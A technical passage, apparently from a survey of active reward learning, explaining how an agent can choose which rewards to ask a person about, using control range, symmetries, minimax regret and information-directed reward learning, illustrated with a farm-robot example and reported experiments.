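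Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might have helped. They also found that the rules led the agent to ask relatively little in the early episodes, when an answer has the longest time to be useful. Each estimate of a reward's value came from a single environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and in many of those environments the reward didn't matter. In the chain, an agent that never asked anything did remarkably well when the penalty for querying was high, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task and an optimistic prior. They don't regard the experiments as a rigorous test. The long-Y results do confirm that queries about unavoidable states are wasted, but the environment was designed to contain many such states.

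Schulze and Evans compare two layouts. In "Late Fork", the agent follows a single path and chooses between two actions at the end, so it should ask only there. In "Early Fork", it chooses between two branches at the start. It can avoid the actions on either branch by taking the other, and all the rewards along a branch count towards the choice, so it should ask everywhere.

The agent searches through simulated futures, including ones in which it queries a reward and uses what it learns. The algorithm has no rule for skipping queries about unavoidable actions. But in a small Late Fork with two such actions before the fork, a query cost of 0.5, and 20 episodes, the agent asked about them with probability zero and asked only at the fork. It did so even without knowing where the actions led, because it could see that it had only one action to choose from.

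This selectivity helped most when time was short. In a Late Fork with four unavoidable actions, an agent could earn at most 1 per episode. Over 30 episodes, Schulze and Evans's agent earned 28.2, compared with 26.1 for an agent that asked about every action the first few times it took it. Over 50 episodes, the selective agent earned less than the other, 45.2 compared with 46.3. A longer run gives an agent more time to make up the reward it lost by asking needless questions. It also gave the selective agent a much larger set of futures to search with the same number of simulations.

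### When the reward of an unavoidable state matters

The advice never to ask about unavoidable states holds only if the answer is informative about just one state. Suppose the ducks that nest at the pond also feed beside the gate, so that the gate is worth −1 if the ducks matter and 0 if the pump matters. The robot visits the gate once whatever it does, but asking about the gate now reveals which case holds. The question is worth 8.64, the same as asking about the pond.

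To allow for correlation, suppose that a surprise of x at state s changes the mean reward of each state t by β(t)·x, with β(s) = 1. A policy's expected return then changes by x times

Σ β(t) · d(t), summed over all states t.

This weighted sum replaces d(s) as the slope of the policy's line, and the relevant control range is the sum's largest value minus its smallest. In the duck example, the surprise at the gate is 0.6 or −0.4, and the matching surprise at the pond is seven times as large, 4.2 or −2.8. The orchard track's slope is therefore 1 + 7 × 1.8 = 13.6, and the pond track's is 1 + 7 × 7.2 = 51.4. The range is 37.8 and E[x⁺] is 0.24, so a question about the gate is worth at most 37.8 × 0.24 ≈ 9.07, the same limit as for a question about the pond.

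Correlation can also make a question useless. Suppose the robot knows that the farmer prefers the orchard to the pond by 0.2, but doesn't know how generously the farmer uses the rating scale. A surprisingly high rating for the pond then raises the robot's estimate of the orchard's reward by the same amount. The expected number of visits to the two places combined is 9 on either track, so the weighted control range is 9 − 9 = 0, even though the pond's range on its own is 5.4.

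Krueger and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit dependencies between rewards, but the agents in their experiments start with independent beliefs about each reward. In a model like Lindner and colleagues', where similar states tend to have similar rewards, an agent that followed the advice literally could skip a useful question about a state it is bound to visit.

An agent may also have to pass through a state but can choose how long to stay. If the farm robot can wait at the gate, its expected visits there range from 1, if it leaves at once, to 10, if it never leaves. Suppose the gate is worth 3 or −3 with equal probability. If the answer is 3, the robot should wait at the gate forever and collect 30, instead of the 11.64 it would get by leaving for the orchard. If the answer is −3, it should leave as planned. The question therefore has an even chance of gaining the robot 18.36,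 so it is worth 9.18, more than the question about the pond.

Discounting has a similar but smaller effect. With γ = 0.9, a single visit counts as 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five. Even if every route ends at the same goal, an agent that can choose between those arrival times has a control range of 0.22 over it. Learning that the goal is worth a great deal could justify a faster and more dangerous route.

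Even if an agent can't avoid a state while doing a task, it may be able to refuse the task, as a chess player can avoid the starting board by declining to play. Suppose there is a 10% chance that leaving by the gate tramples a neighbour's seedlings, which would make the gate worth −20 instead of 0. A robot that has to go out gains nothing by asking, because both tracks do the same damage. Now suppose the robot can stay in the shed for a return of 0. Without asking, it would go out, since its expected return is 8.64 − 2 = 6.64. But if it learned that the gate was worth −20, it would stay in and avoid a loss of 11.36, so the question is worth 0.1 × 11.36 ≈ 1.14.

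### Choke points, likely states and controllable states

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) define a bottleneck, or choke point, as a state that the agent must visit on every path from the start to the goal that has any chance of occurring. To test for one, they give the state a large penalty and the goal a small reward. If the best plan still has a positive value, the agent can reach the goal without passing through the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. They run the test on a simplified model of the task in which the agent can pick any possible outcome of an action.

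A bottleneck isn't necessarily unavoidable in the sense that matters for reward queries. The gate where the robot can wait, for example, is a bottleneck with a large control range. A state with zero control range also doesn't have to be a bottleneck. Suppose rain soaks the robot on nine mornings out of ten, whichever track it takes. Being soaked isn't a bottleneck, because the robot stays dry on the other mornings, but the robot can't change its chance of being soaked.

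Being soaked is also very likely, but likelihood is another poor guide to which states to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's visit-weighted strategy counts the visits of only one policy, so it can select a state that all policies visit equally often. It can also undervalue states that the agent isn't currently planning to visit. In the tree, an agent that heads for leaf 3 reaches leaf 6 only 1% of the time. If all policies are tied before the agent asks, asking about leaf 6 is still worth 82% as much as asking about leaf 3, because the agent could switch to a policy that reaches leaf 6 64% of the time.

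Cohn and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the list of questions on larger maps. One is to consider only the nearest states, which their method chose most often. When actions are unreliable, control tends to decrease with distance, but not at every step. On the inferred reading of the tree, state 1 has a control range of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70, while leaf 3, one step further, has a range of 0.77. Leaf 3's range is larger because the agent gets two chances to steer away from it. If the tree continued for ten levels, the range of the leftmost state would fall to about 0.35.

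The other suggestion is to ask questions that settle what to do at choke points and intersections, where the choice of action strongly affects where the agent spends its time. For reward queries, this usually means asking about the places beyond the intersection, because the intersection's own reward is often part of every route and so doesn't help the agent choose between them.

Whether a state is a bottleneck also depends on the map. Tulli and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects every route to cross the river and pass through the centre, and may want to see both, but doesn't mention them because they seem unavoidable. On the agent's map, the metro could bypass both places, so their value can affect its plan. In their method, the agent collects the bottlenecks from every map the user might have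 in mind. If it can plan a route through all of them, it doesn't need to ask. Otherwise it asks which ones the user wants to visit, choosing its questions to keep the expected burden of asking as low as possible.

The second test map used by Cohn and colleagues is a grid of nine squares with a choke point made of two neighbouring squares. The agent starts in one corner and must pass through at least one of the two on its way to the goal, but it can choose which, so it has a good deal of control over whether it visits each one. These two squares are the best ones to ask about. Choosing the question well matters more here than in the tree. The question with the highest expected myopic gain improved the return by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.851 for a random question. A random question therefore gave 69% of the improvement from the chosen one, compared with 92% in the tree.

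## Symmetry of transitions and equally good questions

The two best squares to ask about in Cohn and colleagues' grid are mirror images of each other. When a map has this kind of symmetry, an agent can sometimes tell that two questions are equally good without working out the value of either.

### What counts as a symmetry

The nine squares are numbered 0 to 8, row by row, with the start at 0 and the goal at 8 in the opposite corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps square 1 with 3, 2 with 6, and 5 with 7. If east is also swapped with south, and north with west, the reflected grid has the same transitions as the original. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) uses a similar grid, in which moving east from one square is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image.

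Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, give an exact definition. A relabelling f pairs each state s with a state f(s), so that every state is the partner of exactly one other state or of itself. For each s, a second relabelling g_s pairs the actions available in s with those available in f(s). They require both transitions and rewards to stay the same. A *transition symmetry* needs only the first part:

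P(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), for all states s and s′ and all actions a.

*Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) also considers only symmetries of the transitions. Such symmetries suit an agent that has a map but doesn't know the rewards, because it can check the map for symmetry but can't check whether two rewards are equal.

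### Why mirror-image questions tie

Asking about s and asking about f(s) are worth the same if the relabelling meets four conditions:

1. It is a transition symmetry.
2. It leaves the start state where it is.
3. It preserves the prior, so any assignment of rewards to states is as probable as the relabelled assignment.
4. It preserves costs, so asking about f(s) costs the same as asking about s.

If the answers can be wrong, the chances of each error must match too.

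To prove this, we can relabel any policy so that the new policy takes action g_s(a) in f(s) whenever the old one takes a in s. Both start in the same place and the transitions match, so the new policy makes as many expected visits to f(s) as the old one makes to s. If the rewards are relabeled in the same way, the two policies have equal returns. Every policy has such a counterpart, so the best available returns are also equal.

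By the third condition, each answer is as likely for f(s) as for s, and hearing it about f(s) gives the agent the relabelled version of the belief it would have had after hearing it about s. The best return after each answer is therefore the same, and so is the average over answers. Subtracting the same current return and the same cost gives the same net value. (The tie also survives if the agent can ask more questions later, because it can relabel those too.)

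Two states can be equally worth asking about without being symmetric. In the uneven tree of the previous section, asking about leaf 4 and asking about leaf 5 are each worth 0.35, but no relabelling swaps the two leaves, because one action is more reliable than the other.

### How the tie can fail

To simplify the tree, suppose both actions succeed with probability 0.9. As before, each leaf is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the others, and there is no discounting. The agent can reach any leaf with probability 0.81 or keep that probability down to 0.01, so each leaf has a control range of 0.80 and a question about it is worth 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. All the questions are therefore equally good, but changing one condition at a time breaks the tie.

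| Condition that fails | Change to the even tree | Values of two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The right-hand action succeeds with only 0.8 | Leaf 3: 0.385; leaf 6: 0.315 |
| Start | The agent starts at the left fork | Leaf 3: 0.40; leaf 5: 0 |
| Prior | Leaf 5 is worth 0.9 or 1.1 | Leaf 3: 0.40; leaf 5: 0.04 |
| Cost | Asking costs 0.10 for leaf 3 and 0.50 for leaf 5 | Leaf 3: 0.30 net; leaf 5: −0.10 net |

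The prior is the easiest of these to overlook. The farm's transitions are symmetric, since swapping the orchard with the pond and one track with the other leaves the map unchanged. But the robot already knows that the orchard is worth 1, so asking about it is worth 0, while asking about the pond is worth 8.64.

Questions can differ in value even when every state has the same marginal prior. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of leaves 3 and 4 is worth 2 and the other is worth 0, while leaves 5 and 6 are independent as before. Each leaf still has an even chance of being worth 2. But asking about leaf 3 or 4 now reveals the value of both, so the agent can head for the good one and collect 1.72 on average instead of 1. That question is therefore worth 0.72, while asking about leaf 5 or 6 is still worth 0.40.

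A decision can also be symmetric even when its rewards look asymmetric. Suppose the left fork gives a known bonus of 1, and each of the two leaves below it is worth 1 less than before. Any route through that fork gains 1 and then loses it, so every policy has the same return as in the original tree, and all four questions are still worth 0.40. Joosten and Küfer (2022) call these hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*. They find such symmetries by changing the rewards in ways that keep the same policies optimal, and use them to simplify the problem of how many newspapers a seller should stock each day.

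### The grid experiment

In Cohn and colleagues' grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. Each square gives a reward of −10, −2, 0 or 1, with unknown probabilities. The agent starts with the same independent, uniform prior over those probabilities for every square, so each has a mean reward of −2.75. The start and goal lie on the fold, and the paper leaves costs out of this test, so folding the grid meets all four conditions. Squares 1 and 3 must therefore be equally good to ask about.

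The choke point described in the previous section makes an answer about square 1 or 3 useful, but it doesn't fully explain why these squares beat the others. If every move succeeded, the agent could take a shortest route that included or avoided any of the seven squares between start and goal. Discounting would then favour squares 1 and 3, because the agent reaches them first. Squares 5 and 7, beside the goal, also tie with each other. They don't have to tie with 1 and 3, because the half-turn that maps one pair onto the other also swaps the start and the goal.

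The experiment compared four ways of choosing the question, using the same scoring as for the tree.

| Method | Average improvement in return |
|---|---|
| Random question | 0.851 |
| Highest expected myopic gain (EMG) | 1.23 |
| Best fixed question | 1.34 |
| All-knowing choice for each world | 4.04 |

EMG is supposed to find the best single question, but the "best fixed question" beat it because that question was chosen with hindsight. EMG has to pick between squares 1 and 3 in advance, and it picks arbitrarily. The best fixed question is whichever one turned out to have the highest average over 10,000 sampled worlds. Similarly, if you toss two fair coins 10,000 times each and then pick the one with more heads, it will have slightly more than the 5,000 you would expect from a coin picked beforehand. Cohn and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by averaging ten such experiments, but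 they still chose the best fixed question afterwards in each one.

Luck in a two-way tie probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 0.11. Choosing the higher of two averages with the same expected value gains about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference between them, so that standard deviation would have to be about 0.28. Each average is over 10,000 worlds, so the difference in value between the two questions in a single world would need a standard deviation of about 28. That seems too large when every square's reward is between −10 and 1. EMG estimated the value of each question from 500 sampled answers, so it may sometimes have chosen a slightly worse square.

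### An answer breaks the tie

In the even tree, the four questions are equally good at first, so the agent can start with any leaf. If it asks about leaf 3, the answer changes how useful the remaining three questions are.

| What the agent knows | Ask about leaf 4 | Ask about leaf 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leaf 3 is worth 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Leaf 3 is worth 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

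If leaf 3 is worth 2, the agent heads for it and expects 0.81 × 2 + 0.19 × 1 = 1.81. Leaf 4, its sibling, can't be worth more than 2, so no answer about leaf 4 would change the plan. An answer about leaf 5 wouldn't change the first move either. It would help only in the 10% of cases where the agent slips to the right-hand fork and has to choose between leaves 5 and 6. The question is worth 0.40 at that fork, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 at the start.

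If leaf 3 is worth 0, the agent goes right. If it slips to the left, it tries for leaf 4, so it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The possible answers to the next question then lead to these returns:

- *Leaf 4:* If it is worth 2, the agent goes left after all and expects 0.81 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.72. If it is worth 0, the agent stays with the right-hand fork and expects 0.90. The average is 1.31, a gain of 0.32.
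- *Leaf 5:* If it is worth 2, the agent heads for it and expects 0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.80. If it is worth 0, the agent heads for leaf 6 and expects 0.90. The average is 1.35, a gain of 0.36.

Leaf 4 is the worse choice because an agent aiming for it may slip into leaf 3, which it now knows is worthless.

Leaves 5 and 6 still tie because swapping them is still a symmetry. The even tree has eight symmetries, since we can swap the two forks or not, and swap the leaves below each fork or not. Only two of these, changing nothing and swapping 5 with 6, keep leaf 3 in place. By the orbit–stabilizer theorem, the number of states equivalent to s is the total number of symmetries divided by the number that leave s fixed, which for leaf 3 is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. For a given number of symmetries, the more states tie with s at first, the fewer symmetries remain after an answer about s.

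### One calculation for a whole class

States that symmetries can turn into one another form a class, and the agent needs to calculate the value of only one question per class. It needs one calculation for the four leaves of the even tree and six for the nine squares of the grid. A map of 1,000 states with eight symmetries might have about 125 classes. With 500 sampled answers per question, the agent would solve about 62,500 planning problems instead of 500,000.

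Symmetry can also shrink some of the planning problems. Ravindran and Barto merge equivalent states into a smaller MDP, solve it, and copy the policy back to the original MDP, where they prove it is still optimal. This requires the rewards to be symmetric as well as the transitions. Before the agent asks anything, a symmetric prior gives it symmetric mean rewards, so it can find its current plan on the smaller MDP. Once it imagines an answer about square 1, that square's mean reward usually differs from square 3's, so it has to plan on the full grid.

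The agent also has to find the symmetries. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove that this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Standard software performs well on typical cases of that problem, and they use it to find symmetries of MDPs. If beliefs about different states are independent, the same method should work for reward queries when the reward labels are replaced with labels for each state's prior and query cost, and the start state gets its own label. If the beliefs are correlated, the agent must also check that each candidate symmetry preserves the correlations.

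An answer breaks the symmetry between states, but getting the same answer about a different state leads to the same beliefs with the states relabelled. Learning that leaf 3 is worth 2, for example, puts the agent in the same position as learning that leaf 5 is worth 2, with the two leaves swapped. Four leaves with two possible answers each give eight situations, but the agent needs to work out its next question for only two of them.

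*The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) uses this idea in a system that asks users what they want before acting. Its examples include a robotic wheelchair choosing among ten destinations. The system can ask an open question, ask the user to confirm a guess, or act. If all wrong guesses are equally bad and all requests are equally easy to recognise, the best type of action depends only on how the probabilities are spread. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.1 to "play a CD" and 0.9 to "play the TV". It sorts the probabilities in descending order, looks up the best type of action for (0.9, 0.1), and finds "confirm the more likely request". It then asks whether the user wants the TV.

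Doshi and Roy tested the symmetric method with 5 to 50 possible goals. When the number of stored beliefs grew with the number of goals, it performed about as well as a standard planner and took far less time, by orders of magnitude on larger problems. When both methods could use at most 100 beliefs, the standard planner got worse as goals were added, while the symmetric method stayed near-optimal with only 11 beliefs. Doshi and Roy acknowledge that real requests differ in how easily a system recognises them and in how much a mistake annoys the user. They suggest using the symmetric solution as a starting point for solving the more realistic model.

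### Sharing an answer across a class

One answer can serve for every state in the class only if the rewards themselves are equal. A symmetric prior means that the agent expects the same reward from each leaf, but one leaf may still be worth 2 and another 0. An agent that learns that leaf 3 is worth 2 and records 2 for all four leaves will value every route equally. If it then heads for leaf 6, it will collect 1.01 on average instead of 1.81.

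When the rewards in a class are equal, sharing helps an agent that is choosing between classes. It doesn't help in the even tree, where the agent always ends at exactly one leaf. If all four leaves were known to be worth the same, asking about them would be useless.

*Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (De Santi, Arangath Joseph and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where it is valid to share measurements between states. An agent moves around taking noisy measurements of an unknown quantity, such as pollution spreading from a central source. Places at the same distance from the source are equally polluted, so the agent pools their measurements and plans where to go next on a smaller map with one state for each distance.

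They proved an upper bound on the number of samples this method needs to get close to the best sampling strategy. The bound is proportional to Φ^(3/2), where Φ is the number of classes divided by the number of states. The pollution test had 30 distances and 8 angles, so 240 states. If all eight angles are equivalent, there are 30 classes and Φ is 1/8, which makes the bound about 23 times smaller. In their simulations, the method learned from fewer samples and ran faster than the same algorithm without symmetry.

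A second test involved the toxicity of compounds built from up to five elements of three kinds. Treating compounds with the same elements in a different order as equivalent reduced 363 states to 55 and again made learning more efficient. The bound doesn't strictly cover this test, because it assumes classes of equal size, and here they range from one member, for compounds made of a single element, to 30. Assuming that order doesn't affect toxicity is also a simplification, as real molecules with the same atoms, such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, can have very different effects.

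These gains apply to an agent that is trying to measure the quantity everywhere. An agent that asks about rewards to improve its policy may gain much less, since it might have needed only one or two answers anyway.

Later work extends the theory to agents that learn to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) builds known symmetries of both rewards and transitions into the agent's model. Its bound on how much information the agent could gain from its observations shrinks in proportion to the number of symmetries. The agent with these symmetries built in did much better than the ordinary version on an adapted Frozen Lake (a standard test environment) and on a design problem about placing objects.

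In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bound the number of episodes in which an agent performs noticeably worse than the best policy. Their agent knows the rewards and has to learn the transitions, the reverse of the problem here. They divide the bound by the sizes of the classes of states, actions and next states separately, which seems to count some of the saving twice. The nine-square grid has 36 combinations of a square and an action. Folding the grid leaves 18 distinct combinations, but dividing by two for the states and again for the actions would leave 9. Cioba and colleagues avoid this by counting classes of state-action pairs directly.

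Real environments are rarely perfectly symmetric. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a robot whose move works in one position but hits an obstacle in the rotated position. They prove that if an agent averages over supposedly equivalent states, an error in one place can spread to its value estimates everywhere, and the bound on that error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). For example, if two ponds look like mirror images but are worth 5 and −2, averaging gives 1.5 for both. Each reward is then wrong by 3.5, and with γ = 0.9 the agent's estimates of long-term value could be wrong by as much as 35. They instead train one predictor that assumes symmetry and another that doesn't, and stop using symmetry where the two disagree most. Their agents outperformed both strictly symmetric and approximately symmetric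 ones in grid, walking and object-handling tasks.

Slight asymmetry does much less harm when the agent uses symmetry only to choose a question. If two states are nearly equivalent, an agent that asks about the slightly worse one loses only the small difference in value between the two questions. But if it also copies the answer to the other state, it may lose the question's entire value.

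## Uncertain rewards and rewards that change the decision

An agent can use symmetry only to identify when two questions are equally useful. When they aren't, the simplest way to choose is to ask about the reward the agent is least sure of. This requires no planning, but it can lead the agent to ask a useless question.

Suppose the farm has a third track, to an old quarry, and every track now always leads to its intended destination. The orchard is still worth 1, and the pond is worth 5 with probability 0.4 and −2 otherwise. The quarry is full of loose rock and is worth −10 or −30 with equal probability.

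| Place | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Control range | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Pond | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Quarry | −20 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The robot is least sure about the quarry, but it will go to the orchard whether the farmer says −10 or −30. The control range doesn't distinguish the quarry question from the pond question, since the robot can reach or avoid either place completely. The upper limit from the earlier section, control range × E[x⁺], is 45 for the quarry and 15.1 for the pond. This ranks the questions in the wrong order because the limit doesn't account for how much worse the quarry looks before the answer.

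Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008) illustrate this point with a surveillance helicopter in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger and colleagues later used the same title). The designer may not know whether low flying causes a crash 90% or 95% of the time, but this hardly matters, because the helicopter should stay high either way. Its chance of getting a good photograph from a given angle matters a great deal. They therefore measure how much each number in the designer's model would have to change before the current policy stopped being best, and the agent investigates the numbers that need the smallest change. On the farm, the pond's reward would have to rise by 0.2 to change the best policy, and the quarry's by 21.

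They count it as an advantage that this measure doesn't require the designer to say how uncertain each number is. But without that information, the agent can't tell which numbers are uncertain. If the robot already knew the pond's reward to within 0.1, the pond would still be at the top of its list, although no possible answer could change its plan. A good rule has to consider both how uncertain a reward is and whether learning it could change the decision. Researchers have developed one family of such rules for agents that reason about the worst case and another for agents that use probabilities.

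### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier's agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. They define *minimax regret* in three steps:

- The regret of a policy under a reward function r is the best return possible under r minus the policy's own return under r.
- The maximum regret of a policy is its largest regret under any r that the bounds still allow.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve.

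If the minimax regret is 3, the agent has a policy that no other policy can beat by more than 3, whatever the true rewards are.

Earlier work on uncertain MDPs mostly used the *maximin* rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return. Suppose the robot is on the original farm, where it sometimes slides onto the wrong track, and the pond could be worth anything from −2 to 5. The maximin robot plans as if the pond were worth −2 and goes to the orchard. It ignores the 21.6 it would lose if the pond were worth 5.

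Regan and Boutilier compute minimax regret as a game between the agent and an adversary, who picks a reward function and a rival policy to make the agent look as bad as possible. On the farm, the game arrives at the mixed policy from the opening section in three rounds:

1. The agent starts with any policy, say the orchard track. The adversary replies with a pond reward of 5 and the pond track, for a regret of 21.6.
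2. The agent finds its best policy against that one reply, which is the pond track. The adversary now replies with a pond reward of −2 and the orchard track, for a regret of 16.2.
3. Against both replies, the agent does best by choosing the orchard track with probability 3/7 and the pond track otherwise, for a regret of 9.3. The adversary can't find anything worse, so the game ends.

The agent's half of each round is about as easy as ordinary planning. The adversary's half is much slower because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier also tried a shortcut that lets these variables take fractional values. On random problems, its average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. It took less than three seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions.

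### Two ways to choose a bound query

The agent narrows the bounds with *bound queries* of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The number b is halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them. A person who finds numbers awkward can answer an equivalent question by choosing between a certain outcome and a lottery over two others.

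Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. Let Δ(s, a) be the gap between the bounds on the reward, f(s, a) the expected visits under the agent's minimax-regret policy, and g(s, a) the expected visits under the adversary's policy.

- *Halve largest gap* picks the pair with the largest Δ(s, a).
- *Current solution* picks the pair with the largest value of f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) or g(s, a) · Δ(s, a), whichever is greater.

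The reasoning behind the second rule is that minimax regret can't fall if the answer affects neither the agent's policy nor the adversary's.

Suppose the gate is worth between −10 and 10, a gap of 20, while the pond's gap is 7. Under the "halve largest gap" strategy, the agent asks whether the gate is worth at least 0, and minimax regret stays at 9.3 whatever the farmer says. The "current solution" strategy multiplies each gap by the number of visits an adversary on the pond track makes to that state, which gives 1 × 20 = 20 for the gate and 7.2 × 7 = 50.4 for the pond. The agent therefore asks whether the pond is worth at least 1.5. If the farmer says yes, the pond track is best for every value still possible, and minimax regret falls to zero. If the farmer says no, it falls to 2.3.

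In the random problems described earlier, the current solution strategy had usually found a near-optimal policy before the fiftieth question, and it spent the rest of its questions proving that no other policy could beat it. It never asked about most of the rewards, but it asked about a few up to eight times, halving the gap each time, so that eight questions shrank it to 1/256 of its original width.

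Using regret instead of maximin also made a large difference. In the server problem, where answering a single question requires heavy simulation, the regret-based agent asked about 12% of the state-action pairs, while an agent that used the same visit-weighting with maximin policies asked about 68%. In the random problems, the regret-based agent also had the better worst-case return after the first few questions, although the maximin agent was optimising worst-case return.

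These experiments used simulated people who always answered correctly. One wrong "yes" to a bound query about the pond would permanently rule out its true value. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

The current solution can still pick a state that every policy visits equally often, as it would on the farm if the gate's gap were 60 instead of 20. A state's reward affects the choice of policy only if some policies visit that state more often than others.

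### Information about the difference between two policies

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses this difference. The agent has a probability distribution over rewards, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the agent's current beliefs and find the best policy for each. These policies are the plausible candidates.
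2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that is expected to be most informative about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs with the answer, and start again.

When the questions run out, the agent plans with the mean reward.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the questions that would reveal most about which policy is best. The agent would need a probability for every possible policy, and there are far too many. It would also ask questions to separate policies that are almost equally good, where choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference.

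The calculation is simplest with a *Gaussian process*, a model in which the rewards of any group of states have a joint normal distribution. Let v(s) = d₁(s) − d₂(s) be the difference in expected visits to s between the two chosen policies. Their difference in return is Σ v(s) · r(s). A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is also normal, and its variance is

variance = Σ Σ v(s) · v(t) · Cov(r(s), r(t)), summed over all pairs of states s and t.

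The entropy of a normal distribution, which measures its uncertainty in information theory, increases with its variance and depends on nothing else. So step 2 picks the two policies with the largest variance, and step 3 picks the question that leaves the smallest. Asking about state s removes

(Σ v(t) · Cov(r(s), r(t)))² ÷ (Var r(s) + noise variance), with the sum over all states t.

If the agent's beliefs are normally distributed, this amount doesn't depend on the answer, so the agent doesn't need to simulate answers. If the rewards are also independent and the answers exact, the formula simplifies to v(s)² · Var r(s), the squared difference in visits times the variance of the reward.

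Suppose the farm robot has independent normal beliefs and is comparing the two tracks on the original map.

| State | Standard deviation | Difference in visits | Variance removed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchard | 1 | 5.4 | 29.2 |
| Pond | 3 | −5.4 | 262.4 |

An agent that chooses questions to learn as much as possible about the reward function asks about the gate, because its reward has the largest predicted variance, which in a Gaussian process makes the answer the most informative. IDRL asks about the pond instead, which removes 90% of the uncertainty about which track is better. If both policies visit a state equally often, then v(s) = 0 and the state's reward doesn't affect the comparison, however uncertain it is. Asking about such a state helps only if its reward covaries with the rewards of states that do affect the comparison, as when the ducks that nest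 at the pond also feed by the gate.

IDRL measures information rather than expected gain, so it can disagree with expected myopic gain (EMG). Its sampling step usually, but not always, excludes questions with low EMG. In the farm example with the quarry, if the robot has normal beliefs with the means and standard deviations in the first table, the quarry beats the orchard in fewer than 2% of the reward functions the robot might draw. With five draws per round, the quarry track is a candidate in fewer than one round in ten. But when it is a candidate, the quarry's large variance puts the track in the chosen pair, and the robot asks about the quarry. The EMG of that question is about 0.6, compared with about 11 for the question about the pond.

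In return, IDRL needs far less planning than EMG. With five candidates, IDRL solves five planning problems before each question, while EMG solves half a million on a map of 1,000 states.

### How well IDRL works

Lindner and colleagues first tested IDRL on small maps with simulated answers. One was a 10 × 10 grid with random walls and two objects of each of ten types. Another, called Junction, offered two paths. Every state on one path had a reward of 0.8, while the other path included a higher reward but had a lower average. The agent moved back and forth at random along whichever path it chose, so only the average mattered. An agent that looks for the highest single reward asks the wrong questions on this map. On all the small maps, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the other methods tested, although its reward estimates were usually less accurate over the whole map.

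The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The agent could ask for 20 ratings of short movement clips. The table gives the regret of the policy it then learned, so lower is better.

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
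| Best chance of finding a higher reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated every round | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Seeking information about the reward was no better than asking at random, because both methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the starting point and asked about clips farther along as the robot learned to move. It was also slower, taking about 40 hours compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of IDRL's advantage.

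Elsewhere the gains were smaller. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than seeking information about the reward, probably because the reward depended on just a few features of the car's position and speed, so almost any answer was useful everywhere. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with neural networks and gave it 1,400 comparisons of clips on standard robot-movement tasks. It learned faster on average, but on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it did worse than asking random questions, even though they had tuned its settings on that task. They suspect much of the variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

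Later work by Merker and colleagues directs questions by changing the agent's starting beliefs. They still choose the question that gives the most information about the reward. Their robot has already watched a person demonstrate the task, and it estimates which features the person attended to. It keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features do not affect the reward. The remaining uncertainty is then all about features for which an answer is useful. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this method beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

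The starting beliefs matter too. In one of their comparisons, another robot aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept its mistaken beliefs about them, and it learned the reward more slowly. In a study with 12 people, correcting the robot's beliefs helped significantly, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about.

### Asking what to do instead of what it is worth

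The same contrast appears when the agent asks people what to do. A third option, between targeting uncertainty about the reward and targeting the value of an answer, is to ask about the state where the agent is least sure of the right action. Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed this in 2009. Their agent works out the best action in each state under every reward function it considers possible, then asks about the state where the action probabilities have the highest entropy.

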